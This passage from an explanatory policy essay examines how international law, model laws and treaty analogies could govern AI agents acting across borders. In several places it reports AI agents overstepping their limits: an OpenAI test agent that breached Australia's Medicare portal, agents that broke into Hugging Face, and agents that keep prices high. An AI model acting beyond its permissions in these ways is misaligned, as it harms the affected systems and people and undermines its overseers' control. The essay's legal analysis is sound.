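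International law generally holds states responsible for their own conduct and not for that of private companies. The World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019) sets out the main exceptions, which apply when a state directs or controls the private conduct or later adopts it as its own. The second exception dates from the Tehran hostage case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible for students' 1979 occupation of the US embassy once Iran's leaders had endorsed it.

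Nothing published suggests that US officials directed OpenAI's test or approved of the breach, so the agent's conduct cannot be attributed to the United States. If a government ministry had deployed the agent, its conduct would probably be attributable to that state. A state is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd if it could escape that responsibility by giving the same work to software.

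A state can breach a separate duty by failing to deal with someone else's conduct. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

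This duty of due diligence requires only reasonable efforts to prevent harm. Australia would have trouble relying on it for three reasons. First, OpenAI knew of the breach by August, long after the agent's visit had ended, but nobody has shown that the US government also knew by then. Second, states disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. A group of government experts at the UN endorsed the idea in 2015 but listed it among voluntary norms. Third, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to international law on cyber operations, treats the duty as binding but limits it to operations with serious adverse consequences, and Australian ministers described the Medicare breach as minor.

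The United States would find it harder to deny responsibility for a second breach. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, so US officials can no longer say they had no reason to expect another. But Albania knew of a particular minefield, and general knowledge that agents sometimes escape their limits supports at most a duty to regulate developers with reasonable care. States have not agreed on what that duty would require.

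### UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting

International rules are more developed for agents that make contracts. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a text for legislatures to copy, so it binds nobody until a state enacts it.

The school's purchasing agent might order 3,000 laptops from a foreign seller instead of 30, for $1.42 million instead of $14,200. Under the Model Law, the contract would not be invalid merely because no person reviewed the order. The normal requirements for a contract, such as an offer and an acceptance, would still apply.

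The Model Law also covers whose order it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what their systems do, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. This rule works well for a buyer with one system. In this delegation chain, however, both the school and the company that runs the purchasing agent could be said to "use" it, and the Model Law has no rule for choosing between them.

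The rule on unexpected actions might still let the school avoid paying. The seller may not rely on the order if the school could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the school did not expect it. A seller that had just quoted a 400-pupil school for 30 laptops would probably lose, but one that regularly supplies whole school districts might win.

When the seller also acts through an agent, a court must decide what the seller "knew". Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led to automated sales of a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority examined what the programmer had known when writing the seller's program and let the trades stand. That test is little help with an agent whose developer never considered laptops. The Model Law's test of what the seller should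 have known is easier to apply, because a court can answer it from the circumstances of the sale.

No major economy is known to have enacted the Model Law, but many jurisdictions already have some of its rules. Australia, Singapore and most US states, for example, recognise contracts formed between automated systems. The Model Law also governs only the parties to a contract, so it does not help Medicare, which had no contract with OpenAI, or patients shut out of appointments by other people's agents.

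### Collision rules, aviation standards and space liability

Older treaties deal with ships, aircraft and satellites that cause harm far from home. Each relies on something physical that a state can control.

| | Collision regulations (1972) | Chicago Convention on aviation (1944) | Space Liability Convention (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | States, through the International Maritime Organization | The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote | States, in the treaty itself |
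| How they change | Amendments take effect unless more than a third of the parties object | Standards take effect unless most members object, and a state may declare that it differs | An amendment binds only the states that accept it |
| Who enforces them | The state where the ship is registered, and ports | The state of registration, and states that refuse entry | The injured state, by diplomatic claim |
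| Physical chokepoint | Flag and port | Airspace | Launch |

The collision regulations come closest to governing interaction itself. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other must normally hold its course. Neither crew needs to know the other ship's owner, destination or plans. A similar rule could settle what happens when two agents try to change the same booking, for example by making the later request wait.

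Ships follow collision rules partly because both captains want to avoid a collision. The rules solve what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. Rules of this kind would not stop two sellers' agents from keeping prices high, because both sellers gain from the high prices. Shipowners can also choose where to register their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, although few of those ships have owners there. Ports partly compensate for this by inspecting foreign ships and detaining dangerous ones.

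Aviation has stronger enforcement because a state can close its airspace. In 2015, ICAO published a serious concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand reformed its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. States must also accept one another's certificates for aircraft that meet the minimum standards, so each country doesn't have to inspect every plane.

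An Australian parliamentary committee has suggested something similar for AI. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to leading developers, and would let companies that train models abroad meet this requirement through a network of national AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Mutual recognition would spare developers dozens of separate inspections. But it may work less well for agents than for aircraft, because an aircraft behaves much the same in every country, while an agent that passed its tests in California may act differently when it meets very different agents elsewhere.

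The Space Liability Convention avoids the problem of attribution. The state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the site must compensate for damage on the ground even if a private company owned the object and nobody was careless. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The risk of such claims gives governments a reason to license launches and require insurance.

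Under an equivalent treaty for agents, Australia would not need to show that the US government knew about OpenAI's test. The treaty would need a broader definition of damage than the space convention's, which covers death, injury and harm to property, but not the reading of files. Only states can claim under the convention, so Australia would have to decide to bring the claim, and a company in Hugging Face's position would depend on its government's willingness to bring one against another government.

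The convention is weakest where two objects interact, because compensation for damage in orbit requires proof of fault. In February 2009, an American company's working satellite and a defunct Russian one collided above Siberia and produced thousands of pieces of debris. Neither government is known to have claimed compensation under the convention. A treaty for agents that copied the convention's distinction would help Medicare but not the victims of emergent harm.

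### Compute, payments and model providers

Agents have no nationality, and border officials do not see them arrive. The nearest equivalent to a rocket launch is their use of computing power. Large data centres are easy to spot and few companies can afford them, so a government could license the testing of powerful agents there, much as it licenses launches. Such licensing would have covered the Medicare agent, but it would miss a smaller agent running on someone's own computer. One data centre may also host agents for thousands of owners in other countries.

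Banks and card networks are a second chokepoint. They already identify customers and block payments to people under sanctions, so they could refuse transactions from agents without a verified principal. But neither the Medicare agent nor the agents that broke into Hugging Face paid for anything. Payment controls are therefore much better suited to preventing fraud and unauthorised purchases than intrusions.

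Model providers can cut off users in many countries at once. Information Age's *Call to action* reports that a US directive withdrew Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models from all non-Americans on national security grounds. The directive is good evidence that restricting access through the provider works, but also that the provider's home government controls it. Australia could ask an American provider to suspend an agent, but the US government could order the suspension. Neither government can recall an openly available model once people have downloaded it.

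Even a small state has some control over foreign visitors because they arrive through its ports and airfields. Control over AI agents lies mostly with the few states that host the leading developers and data centres. Other states would therefore gain the most from a treaty but have the least to offer in return.

### The UN, the Council of Europe and the US–China channel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. The dialogue brings together governments and other groups, and is set to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and both are limited to non-military AI. The panel could study how agents interact across borders, but its mandate does not single out the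 subject.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, would bind the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025. States may decide how far to apply its rules to private companies. The convention largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach ran on an unreleased model in an internal test, so the exclusion might well cover a repeat of that breach. The convention has no separate rules for interactions between agents.

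After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, along with a continuing dialogue between the two governments. The channel could prevent either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. The announcement set no rules for how agents should behave, and an arrangement between two states gives a third, such as Australia, no right to a warning.

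### A treaty now, or national law first?

The strongest reason to start on a treaty now is that the country where the harm occurs may depend entirely on a foreign company to report it voluntarily. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to send an email. A national law can require companies that do business in the country to report such harm, but it cannot easily require this of other companies. A country that legislates alone also risks a dispute with the provider's government. The US government had already criticised Australia's rules for social media companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

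States can sometimes conclude a treaty within months. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it came into force a month later. They could agree quickly because the convention required little more than a prompt warning and some basic facts, and left reactor design to each country.

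One argument for starting with national law is that maritime collision rules developed this way. Britain wrote a set of rules in consultation with France in 1863, and more than 30 countries had adopted them by the end of 1864. An international conference took up the subject only in 1889, when captains already had decades of experience with the rules. Nobody has comparable experience with agents, and several of the remedies tested so far have worked only in small simulations. Treaties can also be slow to change (states have never amended the Space Liability Convention), so one written today might fix a poor definition of "agent" in place for a generation.

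National laws also let countries try different rules. Australia might find that large penalties discourage companies from looking for breaches, while another country might learn more about breaches by protecting companies that report them. The committee in Canberra already proposes some protection. Regulators could not use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. A treaty without the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would achieve little. The US government has preferred voluntary agreements at home, so it is unlikely to accept detailed treaty obligations.

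Chernobyl supports an agreement to warn other states, while the collision rules support one on how agents must behave. Requirements for agents' behavior are still too uncertain to put in a treaty. A duty to warn is simpler, and Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. States could agree to pass on a warning within 48 hours, name an office that receives such warnings at any time, and require the company to preserve its logs until the affected country has had a chance to request them. Each state would first need a domestic law requiring companies to report to it, so that it has the information to pass on.

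The threshold for this duty would need care. The nuclear convention applies to releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety, and a developer might have judged the Medicare breach too minor to meet a similar test. Any unauthorised access to another country's systems would be a clearer trigger. But agents that raise prices or fill appointment books across several countries may do so without any unauthorised access, so those countries' governments would still have to find the pattern themselves.
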